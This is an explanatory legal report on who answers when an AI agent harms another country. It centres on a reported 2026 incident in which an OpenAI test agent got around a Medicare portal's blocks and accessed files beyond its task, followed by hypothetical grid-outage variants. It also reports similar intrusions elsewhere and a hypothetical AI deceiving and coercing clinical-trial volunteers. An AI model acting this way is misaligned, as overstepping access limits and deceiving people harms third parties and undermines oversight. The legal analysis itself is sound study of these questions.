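# Who answers when an AI system harms another country: the developer, its home state and the risk of retaliation

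## The parties, the legal terms and a first real case

Companies now run AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by taking actions, such as writing code or using websites, with little human direction. An agent running on a company's computers in one country can reach machines in almost any other. In June 2026, an agent that OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, was using for an internal test broke into an Australian government website that holds health statistics, without being told to. The damage was slight. If it had been serious, Australia would have wanted to know who owed it compensation, whether the US government had broken international law, and what Australia could do in return. Lawyers have worked out answers to such questions for factory smoke, nuclear plants and falling satellites, but those answers apply only partly to software that acts without orders.

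### The parties

The developer is the company or body that trains an AI model and controls its release. The deployer puts the model to use, and may be the developer itself or another organisation, such as a bank that uses the model for customer service. A user gives the deployed system a task and may know little about how it works. One organisation can fill all three roles, as OpenAI did in June when its researchers set its own model to work. When different organisations fill them, the one that could have prevented a harm may not be the one that set the task.

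The home state is the state under whose jurisdiction the developer works. It can be hard to identify for a large company, which may have its legal seat in one country, train its models in a data centre in another and run its tests from an office in a third. Each of those governments has some jurisdiction over the company.

The injured state is the one that suffers the harm, whether on its territory or to its rights. The individual victims are the people and firms within it that bear the loss. Their interests only partly overlap with their government's. A hospital that loses power wants its costs back, while the government may care more about an admission or a promise that nothing similar will happen again. Both the state and the victims can be harmed without ever having had any dealings with AI. Stone (2026), in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, makes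 this point about the Australian officials who had to investigate the June intrusion: an organisation can decide never to use an agent and still have to deal with the work that one creates.

### Paying, breaking a rule and deserving blame

After an accident, people often ask at once who must pay, who broke a rule and who deserves blame. When the Australian case became public, Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) put a headline about criminal charges above a line about who pays. In the same article, Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, wanted Australia to prosecute the company and wanted its officers held accountable. Being right about one of these demands doesn't make a person right about the others.

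Liability is a duty to compensate for harm. In a common-law country such as Australia or the United States, a claimant normally has to show that the defendant's carelessness more likely than not caused the loss. Some activities carry strict liability, which does not depend on proof of fault, so a company can owe large sums even if it did everything the law required.

In a criminal case, a common-law prosecutor has to prove the offence beyond reasonable doubt, and for most serious offences that includes the defendant's state of mind. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer interviewed by Information Age, thought such offences fit AI agents poorly. An agent has no legal personality, so it cannot legally hold intent or knowledge. The prosecutor must prove that the person or company that deployed it had the intent or knowledge, which is hard when the agent acted in ways its operator did not direct or foresee.

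State responsibility means the legal consequences a state faces for breaking an international obligation. This is narrower than the everyday meaning of responsibility, so a minister who "takes responsibility" for a disaster does not thereby admit that the country broke international law. International courts have no single standard of proof, but the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, has required fully conclusive evidence for exceptionally grave charges.

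Blame is a judgement that someone acted badly and deserves condemnation, or even punishment. It depends on what they knew, what they could have foreseen and whether they could have acted otherwise. Criminal law includes some of these factors in its tests. Outside court there is no agreed standard of proof, and people blame others on much weaker evidence than a judge would accept.

### Two layers of law

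Domestic law is the law of a single country. It binds people and companies, sometimes including those outside the country's borders. For example, a country's computer-crime statutes may cover a foreign company whose software enters a server in that country, although bringing the company before a court there is a separate difficulty.

International law mainly binds states. It also applies to individuals for a few crimes, such as genocide, but largely does not apply to companies. The Partnership on AI, an AI policy non-profit, takes this view in Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*. United Nations principles call on companies to identify and prevent harm to human rights, but companies follow them voluntarily and nobody can enforce them internationally.

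A state does not answer for a company merely because the company is its national. If an American firm's software breaks into a foreign ministry's network, the break-in is not an act of the United States for that reason alone. It becomes one only through attribution, the legal finding that conduct counts as an act of a state. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the rules for attribution in its 2001 Articles on State Responsibility, and governments and courts accept much of that text as customary law. Reports on hacking often use "attribution" to mean the factual finding of which system and which operator caused an event, which this report calls identification. An investigator can identify the operator beyond any doubt and still have no legal ground for attributing its conduct to a state.

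The Partnership on AI's paper goes further, stating that the actions of AI agents are not directly attributable to a state. That holds for an agent that a private company runs for its own purposes, but it is too strong as a general statement, since what an army's agent does is as much the army's act as firing a missile. The legal position of the same intrusion can therefore depend on who runs the agent. According to the paper, international law prohibits states from using agents to undermine another state's sovereignty. If an American intelligence agency had sent an agent into the Australian server, that would at least have raised the question of a breach, though governments disagree about how serious an intrusion has to be. When a company's agent enters a server by accident, that question does not arise in the same form.

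A state can still breach its own obligations in connection with a company's conduct. The obligation most likely to apply is due diligence, the duty to take reasonable measures to prevent serious harm to other states from its territory. The breach is then the state's own failure to take those measures. A state that breaches an obligation must stop the breach and repair the harm, and the injured state may respond with countermeasures, which are non-forcible steps that would normally be unlawful, meant to bring the wrongdoer back into compliance.

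### The Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026, early on 19 June in Australia, OpenAI's research team was using an internal model to look up figures on public spending on medicines. The model lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline built from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government later tabled in parliament. The agent first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body, and failed. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public portal with figures on Australia's universal health insurance scheme. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in a *Press conference* (2026) that the portal repeatedly blocked the agent's requests and that the agent found a way around the blocks.

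Once inside, the agent accessed both public and non-public files and wrote to the server. OpenAI's security team later gave Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, a more exact account: the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back one small test file. The team found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything, or kept a way back in. Albanese said that investigators had seen no wider compromise of the agency's network, but stressed that their work was not finished. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor". Marles also described the agent's contact with three other Australian government sites as entirely normal, with only public information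 accessed. That description is slightly too favourable in the case of the Institute of Health and Welfare, where the tabled documents show that the agent had at least tried to access more.

OpenAI did not notice the June intrusion at the time. In July its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the company began to search its records of past runs for similar behaviour. It found the June intrusion on 11 August and notified the government on 10 September. It later said the time between the two was due to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Stone counts 54 days from the intrusion to its discovery, and another 30 before OpenAI notified the government.

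The warning came by email to an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. It arrived at 2.42 am, and staff first saw it the following afternoon in a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the weakness in the portal on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the matter nine days after the email arrived. Marles had met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about a week before the email, and has said he does not know what Altman knew then.

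Albanese made the breach public on 24 September, Australian time, while attending the United Nations General Assembly in New York. He had spoken to Altman that day and objected to the delay and the manner of the notice. Altman conceded that the company had not done enough, according to FBC News' *Government’s AI hack reveal all in the timing* (2026). Within days OpenAI apologised and announced an Australian task force to prevent further incidents, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026).

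No Australian claim against the United States is publicly known, either for compensation or for a breach of international law. Australia may have approached the US government privately, but none of its public steps was directed at the United States. Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive and said it was for the company to explain the breaches. His government sought advice on whether anyone had committed an offence under Australian law, and in November it announced plans for legislation aimed at AI companies, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026) reports that on 21 September Australia also joined more than 20 other countries in backing a general call for control of the most advanced models. A claim against the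 United States would have been awkward anyway, because OpenAI's agents had also targeted American government websites.

Even in this small case, the questions of payment, rule-breaking and blame had different answers. Stone asked officials what the response had cost in staff time and outside help, and nobody could say. Marles said the breach definitely raised questions about whether OpenAI had broken the law. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* later stated flatly that the agent had broken no current law, but it also reported that the federal police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, so no court or prosecutor has tested the point. The two sides partly agreed only on blame. The company apologised, and much of the anger in Canberra was about the late and careless notice, which was a human decision,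 more than about the intrusion.

The Australian government knew whose agent it was because OpenAI told it. Australia's own systems had missed the intrusion, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the official inquiry would examine why. OpenAI still holds most of the evidence. At the press conference, a journalist asked whether a state was behind the agent. Cory Alpert, a researcher at the University of Melbourne, wrote in the Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* that there was no suggestion that Washington or OpenAI had ordered the intrusion. He argued that Australia would have assumed a deliberate political act if the same agent had come from a Russian or Chinese company. Australia also had weeks to find out what had happened, whereas leaders in a more urgent crisis might have minutes.

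### The grid case

The cross-border incidents known so far, including the Medicare breach, are small. Common Dreams (2026) lists other intrusions and attempts by OpenAI's models, at least some of them within the United States: a break-in at RubyGems, an online coding service, and failed attempts on an American university's digital library and on a site that collects public data about American jobs and education. OpenAI has notified dozens of outside organisations. These events took up people's time and damaged trust, and some exposed private systems, but nobody has reported a death from any of them. No court or government has yet had to decide who answers for an AI catastrophe in another country, so any claim about how such a case would go relies on analogy, argument and law made for other purposes.

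Suppose a company in state A is testing a new model. During the test the model, acting as an agent, gets into the control systems of state B's power grid and disables the grid. Nobody at the company ordered or wanted this. The outage kills 2,000 people in B and causes $40 billion in losses. The company is both developer and deployer, A is the home state, and B is the injured state. The individual victims include the families of the dead and every business that lost power. Investigators in B have traced the outage to the model, so identification is settled unless a variant of this example changes that.

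The legal and moral answers depend on facts that this outline leaves open, so five variants supply them. In the first three, the company is still testing the model in-house, while in the last two the model has left the company before the harm occurs.

1. No one in A's government knew of the danger. The company had told its regulator nothing alarming, and no outsider had raised a concern.
2. A's regulator had received a warning. It knew before the test that the model might break into outside systems, and it let the test go ahead.
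3. A's military had commissioned the model. The company was building it under contract when the test went wrong, though the military had no more wish to harm B than the company had.
4. The company had published the model's weights, the learned numbers that make a model work and that let anyone who has a copy run it. Somebody in state C altered the model, and the altered version disabled the grid. The developer is still in A, but the last people to change and run the model were in C.
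5. Thieves stole the weights and ran the model from state D. The company never released it, and D's government may not know that the thieves are there. B's investigators can recognise the model and still not know who was running it.

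## When the developer is liable

In variant 1 of the grid case, nobody in A's government knew of the danger, and the company that ran the test is the obvious party to sue. No country has a complete body of law for AI accidents, so the victims would rely mostly on general tort law, which lets injured people claim compensation from whoever wrongfully or dangerously caused the harm. The details differ between countries, and even between American states. Getting a foreign company before a court and collecting money from it are separate problems, and this section assumes for now that B's victims can do both.

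### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, a victim has to prove that the company owed her a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused harm of a kind it could have foreseen. The duty is usually easy to prove. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that a company owes it to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, with or without a contract. In one of their hypothetical cases, which is close to variant 1, researchers testing a model ask it to write a computer worm, and the worm escapes the test environment and damages property around the world. Van der Merwe and colleagues think it plausible that the developer would be liable under existing American law for careless containment.

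Whether the company was careless depends on what a careful one would have done. Under a formula the American judge Learned Hand gave in 1947, leaving out a precaution is negligent if the precaution costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose cutting the test machines off from the internet would have cost $5 million and prevented a $40 billion outage. If the chance of the outage was one in ten thousand, the expected loss was $4 million and the company could reasonably skip the precaution. If the chance was one in a thousand, the expected loss was $40 million and skipping it was careless. With a new AI agent, nobody may know before the test which probability is closer to the truth.

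In practice, juries seldom apply Judge Learned Hand's test, which weighs the burden of a precaution against the probability and size of the harm it would prevent. They look at what other companies do and whether the defendant broke a safety statute or an industry standard. It therefore helps the developer if all its competitors run equally risky tests, but this isn't a complete defence. In a 1932 case about tugboats without radios, Hand held that a whole industry could be careless.

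The company would also argue that nobody could have predicted an attack on a power grid. Courts generally ask whether the type of harm was foreseeable, rather than the exact sequence of events. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a boy knocked a paraffin lamp into an open manhole that workmen had left unattended, causing an explosion that burned him badly. The House of Lords allowed his claim because burns from the lamp were foreseeable, even though an explosion wasn't.

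After 2026 a developer can hardly claim that an agent breaking into someone else's computer is unforeseeable. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of incidents in which its agents did things nobody intended, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. But a court could go either way on whether a lethal blackout is the same type of harm as an intrusion into a statistics website. Van der Merwe and colleagues call foreseeability a "somewhat nebulous and pliable concept", which judges sometimes use to reject claims they think unfair.

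Most of the evidence of carelessness is in the developer's internal logs and earlier test results. A victim can ask the court to order their disclosure, but needs experts to interpret them. Common-law courts sometimes infer carelessness from the accident itself, as when a barrel falls out of a warehouse window. That inference works when people know from experience that such accidents rarely happen without carelessness, and nobody has that experience with AI agents.

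The European Commission tried to ease the burden of proof for claimants in 2022 with its proposed AI Liability Directive. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. Courts could also have presumed, in some circumstances, that a proven fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally withdrew it later that year. European claimants who allege carelessness therefore still depend on each country's rules of evidence.

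Even a successful negligence claim would cover only part of the $40 billion. In the English case *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), careless contractors cut the power cable to a factory. The factory's owner recovered the loss on the batch of metal that the outage ruined, but not the profit on four more batches that couldn't be melted while the power was off. Under that rule, a business in B that lost sales but suffered no physical damage would get nothing. Some other legal systems, including France's, allow such claims more readily.

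Judges have also limited claims for physical injury after a blackout. In *Strauss v Belle Realty* (1985), a tenant fell on dark stairs during the New York blackout of 1977, which the utility had caused through gross negligence. The state's highest court rejected his claim because his landlord, not he, was the utility's customer for that part of the building. The court said it feared crushing liability if everyone in the city could sue. A developer facing claims from 2,000 families would cite the case. But the developer could be liable for more than a utility is, because its agent actively cut off the power, while a utility merely fails to supply it.

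### Defective products

Under product liability, a victim has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. In principle she does not have to prove carelessness, but many American states require her to show that the manufacturer could have used a safer design at reasonable cost, which is close to proving carelessness.

A defect is hard to show in an AI model. Its behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers, and no engineer can point to the one that failed. An expert could suggest different training or a second system to monitor the first, but would have to show that the change would probably have prevented the harmful action. It is also unclear whether a model is defective if it behaves well a million times and then disables a power grid. Car brakes that failed that rarely might pass as safe, because each failure would kill only a few people, far fewer than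 the loss of a grid could.

American courts have also disagreed about whether software is a product. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues found little case law, and most courts had held that software was not a product unless it was part of a physical object. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), however, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims go forward against the maker of a chatbot app. The ruling was preliminary and did not decide whether the app was defective.

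Product liability applies to companies that sell or otherwise supply products, but the company in Variant 1 was still testing its model in-house. The victims would have a better case if the same model had failed a month after release.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and if technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume it once the claimant has shown that it is likely. When the manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant may be able to sue its importer or authorised representative instead.

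But the directive covers only some of the people and losses in the grid case. Only individuals can claim, so neither the state nor a company in B could use it. They can claim for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, and for damage to property (such as a household's freezer) and data, with exceptions for professional use. The manufacturer has a defence if it had not yet put the product on the market or into service, so claims by victims of a test in A would probably fail even if B were an EU member. Unless a member state has removed this defence, the manufacturer can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, and developers of unpredictable systems will surely try to do so.

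### The agent as an employee

An employer usually has to pay for torts that employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them carefully. If a company's engineer had broken into B's grid to finish an assignment, the victims would need to show that the engineer was an employee who committed a tort in the course of his job. They would not have to prove that management was at fault.

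The rule that employers are liable for their employees' torts could apply to an AI agent only by analogy, because the agent is not a legal person and so can neither be an employee nor commit a tort. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), suggest judging an AI system's actions by objective standards, such as reasonable care, and holding the people and companies behind it responsible. A court would then not have to inquire into the system's state of mind, but it would have to decide how much care to expect of software that is much better than a person at some tasks and much worse at others.

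Unpredictability matters again in deciding what the job included. An employer normally isn't liable for what an employee does entirely for his own ends, but often is liable when he does his assigned work in a forbidden way. The agent in the Medicare case fits the second description fairly well, because it got around the blocks to find the statistics it was assigned to find. If the model in the grid case disabled the grid for reasons unrelated to the test, the company could argue that the model was acting outside its job. In American law, the distinction depends partly on whether the employee meant to serve the employer. That is no easier to determine for a machine than the question of its intent.

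In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued in effect that its chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay. It found that the airline had been careless about the accuracy of its own website, which didn't require treating the chatbot as an employee.

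California has made the same point in a statute, AB 316. Since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. The statute does not create a new claim, so the victim still has to prove everything that negligence or product liability requires. The defendant may also still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault. Evidence that the harm was unforeseeable will often be the same as evidence that the system acted autonomously.

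### Abnormally dangerous activity

Someone who stores explosives in a town must usually pay for the harm if they explode, however careful he was. A victim who claims this kind of strict liability has to prove that the activity was abnormally dangerous and that the harm came from the danger that made it abnormal. To decide whether an activity is abnormally dangerous, American courts consider how large the risk is, how far reasonable care can reduce it, how common the activity is and how valuable it is to society.

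An AI system's unpredictability helps the victim argue for strict liability. If the best available testing cannot show what a model will do, reasonable care cannot remove the risk, which is one of the main reasons to impose strict liability. The activity is also uncommon, since few companies build the most advanced models. Van der Merwe and colleagues think it could conceivably qualify, but warn that courts are reluctant to add to the list of activities that do. Courts also tend not to apply the rule to dangerous objects that have left the maker's control. Strict liability therefore fits Variant 1 better than it would fit a released model.

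When a victim pleads both strict liability and negligence, evidence of negligence can weaken the strict liability claim. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a chemical had leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. The appeals court refused to impose strict liability on the shipper, largely because ordinary care in maintaining the car could have prevented the leak. If B's victims show that an inexpensive barrier would have kept the model off the internet, they strengthen their negligence claim, but the company can use the same evidence to argue against strict liability. The outcome would also depend on whose law applies. Australia's highest court abolished its version of the strict liability rule in 1994 and now treats such cases as negligence.

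Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University in New York, wants courts or legislatures to adopt strict liability. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that negligence trials focus too narrowly on particular precautions. A jury can ask whether the company should have added a monitor, but will seldom ask whether it should have trained such a dangerous model at all. Under strict liability, the company would consider that question itself because it would have to pay for all the harm.

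*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarizes model legislation from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks. The bill would apply strict liability only to catastrophes. The harm must include at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure, in one event or over any 12 months. The bill covers only general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and powerful enough to cause such harm. The grid case would meet the threshold, with 20 times the required number of deaths. Victims would not have to prove carelessness or a defect, and defendants could not blame the machine, as under AB 316.

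The strongest reason for the bill is that the companies hold the evidence victims need. Few families could afford the experts to prove negligence, but the Future of Life Institute overstates the problem when it calls this an impossible burden, since courts can order disclosure. Courts also seldom add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities, so the Institute goes too far in claiming that the law has always treated this kind of risk as one. The bill would be unnecessary if courts already did so. It is still a draft for legislators to adopt.

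### Dividing the loss

The company in variant 1 was both developer and deployer, but often several parties contribute to a harm. Suppose instead that an engineering firm licenses the model and gives it passwords it doesn't need. A user at one of the firm's clients gives the model a reckless task, and B's grid operator ignores a warning about a security flaw in its own software. The operator's own equipment suffers $1 billion of damage, and a court assigns 50% of the fault to the developer, 20% to the engineering firm as deployer, 10% to the user and 20% to the operator.

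Most courts today would reduce the operator's claim by its own share of the fault, leaving $800 million. In legal systems that apply several liability, each defendant pays only its own share, so the developer would owe $500 million, the deployer $200 million and the user $100 million. If the user has no money, the operator loses that $100 million. In systems that apply joint and several liability, the operator can collect the full $800 million from the developer, which must then try to recover the other shares from the deployer and the user. If the user can't pay, the developer bears that loss.

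The operator's carelessness does not reduce what the families of the dead can claim, because the families did nothing wrong and could sue the operator too. Under joint and several liability, they could collect the full amount from the developer, which would then have to seek the operator's share from the operator.

These rules vary even within one country's law. In California, liability for medical bills and lost income is generally joint and several, but each defendant pays only its own share for pain and suffering. Australian states generally keep joint and several liability for personal injury and divide property and financial losses by share of fault. The revised EU directive and the model bill both use joint and several liability, but the bill applies it only among developers and exempts deployers and users from its strict liability.

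Contracts can change who pays in the end. The Future of Life Institute complains that developers use them to push liability onto smaller firms, and its bill would void clauses that force others to cover a frontier developer's losses. Such a clause doesn't bind victims, who never signed it, but the engineering firm in the example might have to reimburse the developer for everything and could go bankrupt because of a model it couldn't inspect.

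When someone deliberately misuses a model, the developer may escape liability entirely. American courts often treat another person's wrongdoing as breaking the chain of causation if the defendant could not have foreseen it. This rule could protect the developer in variant 4 of the grid case, where somebody in C altered a published model. The model bill would hold the developer liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years after it released the weights.

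### When the company cannot pay for a catastrophe

However the loss is divided, a company can pay only what it owns or has insured. If the outage in B costs $40 billion and the developer can pay only $10 billion, the victims recover a quarter of their losses on average. The developer also has less incentive to prevent larger disasters, because once it is bankrupt, further damage costs it nothing more.

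Weil proposes charging the developer for part of the risk earlier, when a smaller accident reveals it. He calls for punitive damages, meaning damages beyond compensation, when a company can pay for the harm it caused but also risked harm too large to pay for. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial fails to find enough volunteers honestly and starts to deceive and coerce people into taking part. Some fall ill, and the developer can afford to compensate them. But the developer was lucky that the trial exposed the system's willingness to deceive before the system could do something much worse.

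Some assumed numbers show how this works. Suppose that testing a model carries a 1% chance of a $40 billion catastrophe:

- The expected harm is 1% of $40 billion, or $400 million.
- The company can pay only $10 billion, so its expected bill is 1% of that, or $100 million.
- The other $300 million of expected harm falls on the victims, and the company has no financial reason to prevent it.
- If a related near miss has a 10% chance, adding $3 billion to the damages for it raises the company's expected bill by 10% of $3 billion, or $300 million.

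Now the company faces the whole $400 million. Suppose a safer test set-up would cost $200 million and remove both risks. Without the added damages, the company would save only $100 million on the catastrophe, plus whatever ordinary damages the near miss would have cost, and might well refuse to buy it. The added damages make the set-up clearly worth buying.

The scheme works only if near misses are reasonably likely. The company can't pay more than $10 billion for a near miss either, so with these numbers the method fails if the chance of one is below 3%. The worst case would be a model that behaved well until it could do enormous damage, because there would be almost no earlier accidents to charge the company for. The near miss must also have the same causes as the catastrophe. Otherwise the company could prevent the small accident without reducing the large risk. Weil would therefore set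 the highest damages for the kinds of accident whose prevention most reduces the larger risk.

Some critics fear that such damages would discourage useful development. Weil replies that a company facing liability can still go ahead if the project is worth more than the harm it is likely to do, and that otherwise it shouldn't go ahead at others' expense. AI may benefit society in ways the developer is never paid for, but he thinks governments should reward those benefits directly, for instance with research subsidies, rather than by letting developers leave their victims uncompensated. This reply is good in principle, but it is weaker if juries set damages far too high or if a competitor in a country without such rules takes over the work.

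Courts would also struggle to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. In the example, a jury that put it at 0.1% would add $300 million to the damages, and one that put it at 10% would have to add $30 billion, more than the company owns. Weil replies that regulators face the same difficulty and have to make their estimates before anything has gone wrong, while a jury can at least hear experts discuss an actual failure. That is true, but a jury must put a figure on the risk to use this formula, and a regulator can require a precaution without one.

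Companies could also hide their near misses. Weil's scheme partly protects against this because the added damages apply only where someone has suffered a loss, and that person can sue. The protection is weak when victims don't notice the harm. At the Australian inquiry, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the Medicare breach might have gone undiscovered if the company had not reported it, according to Information Age. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that they currently choose whether to notify anyone, according to The Standard. OpenAI would have had a strong reason to stay silent if reporting the breach had exposed it to billions in damages.

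So punitive damages would need to be backed by a duty to report incidents and penalties for concealing them. Australia's official review of the breach recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes that the review also suggested exploring protections for developers who disclose incidents and near misses. It is hard to decide how far those protections should go, because barring victims from using a report in court would produce more reports but remove the damages that Weil relies on.

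Current American law would not allow Weil's scheme in most cases. Punitive damages normally require malice or something close to recklessness, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If a near miss caused $50 million of ordinary damage, $3 billion in punitive damages would be 60 times that. Weil recognises that courts or legislatures would have to change the rules, and legislatures are much more likely to do so. The Future of Life Institute's bill wouldn't make that change, because its strict liability begins only once a catastrophe has happened.

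### Criminal law and Australia's response

Compensation does not satisfy people who want the company convicted, but a prosecutor would have difficulty proving intent, as the lawyer Blaine Hattie pointed out. To convict someone of unauthorised access to restricted data under Australia's Criminal Code, a prosecutor must prove that the defendant intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. The main American computer-crime statute also requires intentional access for many of its offences.

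Kwon told the inquiry that the access was accidental. A prosecutor could still try to show that the company itself had the required state of mind. Under the Australian code, a prosecutor can do this by proving that senior managers authorised or permitted the offence, or that the company's culture encouraged or tolerated it. Evidence that managers had watched their agents break into websites for months and let them continue would make such a case at least arguable. No public evidence shows that OpenAI's managers knew of such behaviour in June.

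The need to prove intent is less of an obstacle in the grid case than in the Medicare breach, because some offences that cover deaths do not require it. In Britain, for example, a company commits corporate manslaughter if the way its senior managers run its activities causes a death and is a gross breach of its duty of care. A similar law in B could apply to the 2,000 deaths, but not to a breach in which an agent only reads files.

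On 10 November 2026 the Australian government published the 18 recommendations of its review and said it accepted them all. In a media release quoted in Bot Mutiny, the prime minister called the incident "unacceptable" and OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate". Recommendation 8 is for the Attorney-General's Department to consider reforms to the criminal law. One option is a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when an AI model engages in harmful conduct and the company that developed it did not take reasonable steps to prevent the harm.

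For such an offence, the prosecutor would have to prove what the model did and that the company's precautions fell short, but not that anyone wanted or expected the intrusion. Australia already has a similar offence for companies that fail to prevent their associates from bribing foreign officials, but in those cases a person has paid the bribe and usually committed a crime. The AI offence could apply even if no one else had committed a crime. That makes it similar to negligence with a criminal penalty, and it would bring back the problem of deciding what precautions are reasonable for an unpredictable system. The public wording also leaves open how serious the harm must be.

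Australia has not yet decided to create a criminal offence for AI companies. Head Topics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack* treats the offence as settled, but accepting the recommendation commits the government only to considering options. The government's plans for a new AI safety regulator are firmer. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the regulator could penalise companies that neglect mandatory safety measures, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report incidents quickly. The government intends to introduce the legislation to parliament in 2027. Regulatory penalties normally go to the state, so victims would still have to sue for their own losses.

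Toby Walsh, who wants the people running AI companies to be criminally liable, argued in November that the companies are so rich it is "almost impossible to fine them enough". The offence, as the government describes it, applies to the company. Weil's proposal addresses the opposite concern, that even a rich company may be unable to pay for a catastrophe. Both concerns can be valid, because a fine that would hardly affect OpenAI would still be tiny compared with the losses in the grid case.

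OpenAI faces no criminal penalty for the Medicare breach. Information Age reported that the federal police see "no identified need for further law enforcement action at this stage". The planned laws are unlikely to apply retrospectively to June, because legislatures rarely make past conduct criminal. Albanese did not directly answer when journalists asked whether the breach would have violated the laws had they been in force.

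## Suing a foreign developer or a foreign state

A family in B that lost someone in the blackout may never receive any money from the company in A, even if the company was plainly careless. The family needs a court with power over the company, a body of law that gives it a claim, a judgment, and a way to enforce that judgment against the company's property. Courts have hardly begun to apply these requirements to AI. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) mentions an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely implicated him in a foreign bribery scandal. The claim went no further, so no judge had to decide whether an Australian court had jurisdiction or which country's law applied.

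### A court with jurisdiction

Courts in A have jurisdiction over the company, meaning the power to decide a case against it, because it has its seat there. Suing in B would be easier for the family, and many legal systems allow it if the damage happened on their territory. In *Bier v Mines de Potasse d'Alsace* (1976), a Dutch plant nursery complained that salt discharged into the Rhine by a French mine was harming its crops. The European Court of Justice let the nursery sue either where the mine released the salt or where the damage occurred. An agent that reaches B's machines from A over the internet is a close parallel.

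American courts require more than an injury in the state where the company is sued. A foreign company must normally have directed its own conduct at that state. If a Chinese company's test agent caused a blackout in part of Texas, the company could argue that it hadn't directed any conduct at Texas. That argument would be weaker if the company also sold the agent's underlying model to Texans.

The family could avoid this problem by suing in A, but A's court might decline to hear the case. Under a common-law doctrine called *forum non conveniens*, a judge can dismiss a case that the court has power to hear if a court in another country is clearly more suitable. A US court used this doctrine to dismiss claims against Union Carbide by victims of the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India.

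In December 1984, toxic gas leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The American company Union Carbide owned just over half of the Indian company that ran the plant. India passed a law giving its government the exclusive right to represent the victims, and the government sued Union Carbide in New York, arguing that India's own courts were not equipped for such a case. In 1986 Judge John Keenan sent the claims to India because the plant, its staff and records, most of the witnesses and all the victims were there. India then claimed more than $3 billion in its own courts. In February 1989, with no trial on whether Union Carbide was liable, India's Supreme Court ordered a settlement of $470 million. More than half a million people eventually shared the money, an average of less than $1,000 each before interest.

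Keenan's reasons would mostly help the victims in variant 1 of the grid case, because the developer ran the test itself in A, where its engineers and logs are. Unlike Union Carbide, it could not argue that a separate company was the operator. Bhopal would be a closer precedent if a firm in B had licensed the model and its own staff had deployed it on the grid. Even in variant 1, the developer would point out that the 2,000 deaths occurred in B, and American judges give less weight to a foreign claimant's choice of an American court than to a local claimant's.

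### The law that applies

A court may apply another country's law. The European Union's Rome II Regulation covers most claims for harm outside a contract, and its general rule is to apply the law of the country where the direct damage occurs, wherever the company acted. A German court would therefore normally apply B's law to a death in B, even if the developer was German. American states have no single rule, but many start from the place of injury and then consider which state has the stronger interest in the case.

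This rule can keep B's victims from benefiting from a good law in A. If A adopted strict liability for AI catastrophes but B still required proof of carelessness, the family might have to prove carelessness even in A's courts. If B adopted strict liability for damage on its territory, a court that follows the general rule would apply it to both B's own developers and foreign ones. Rome II lets the court consider the safety rules in force where the company acted, so a developer could use its compliance with A's rules as evidence of care, but that evidence would not be conclusive.

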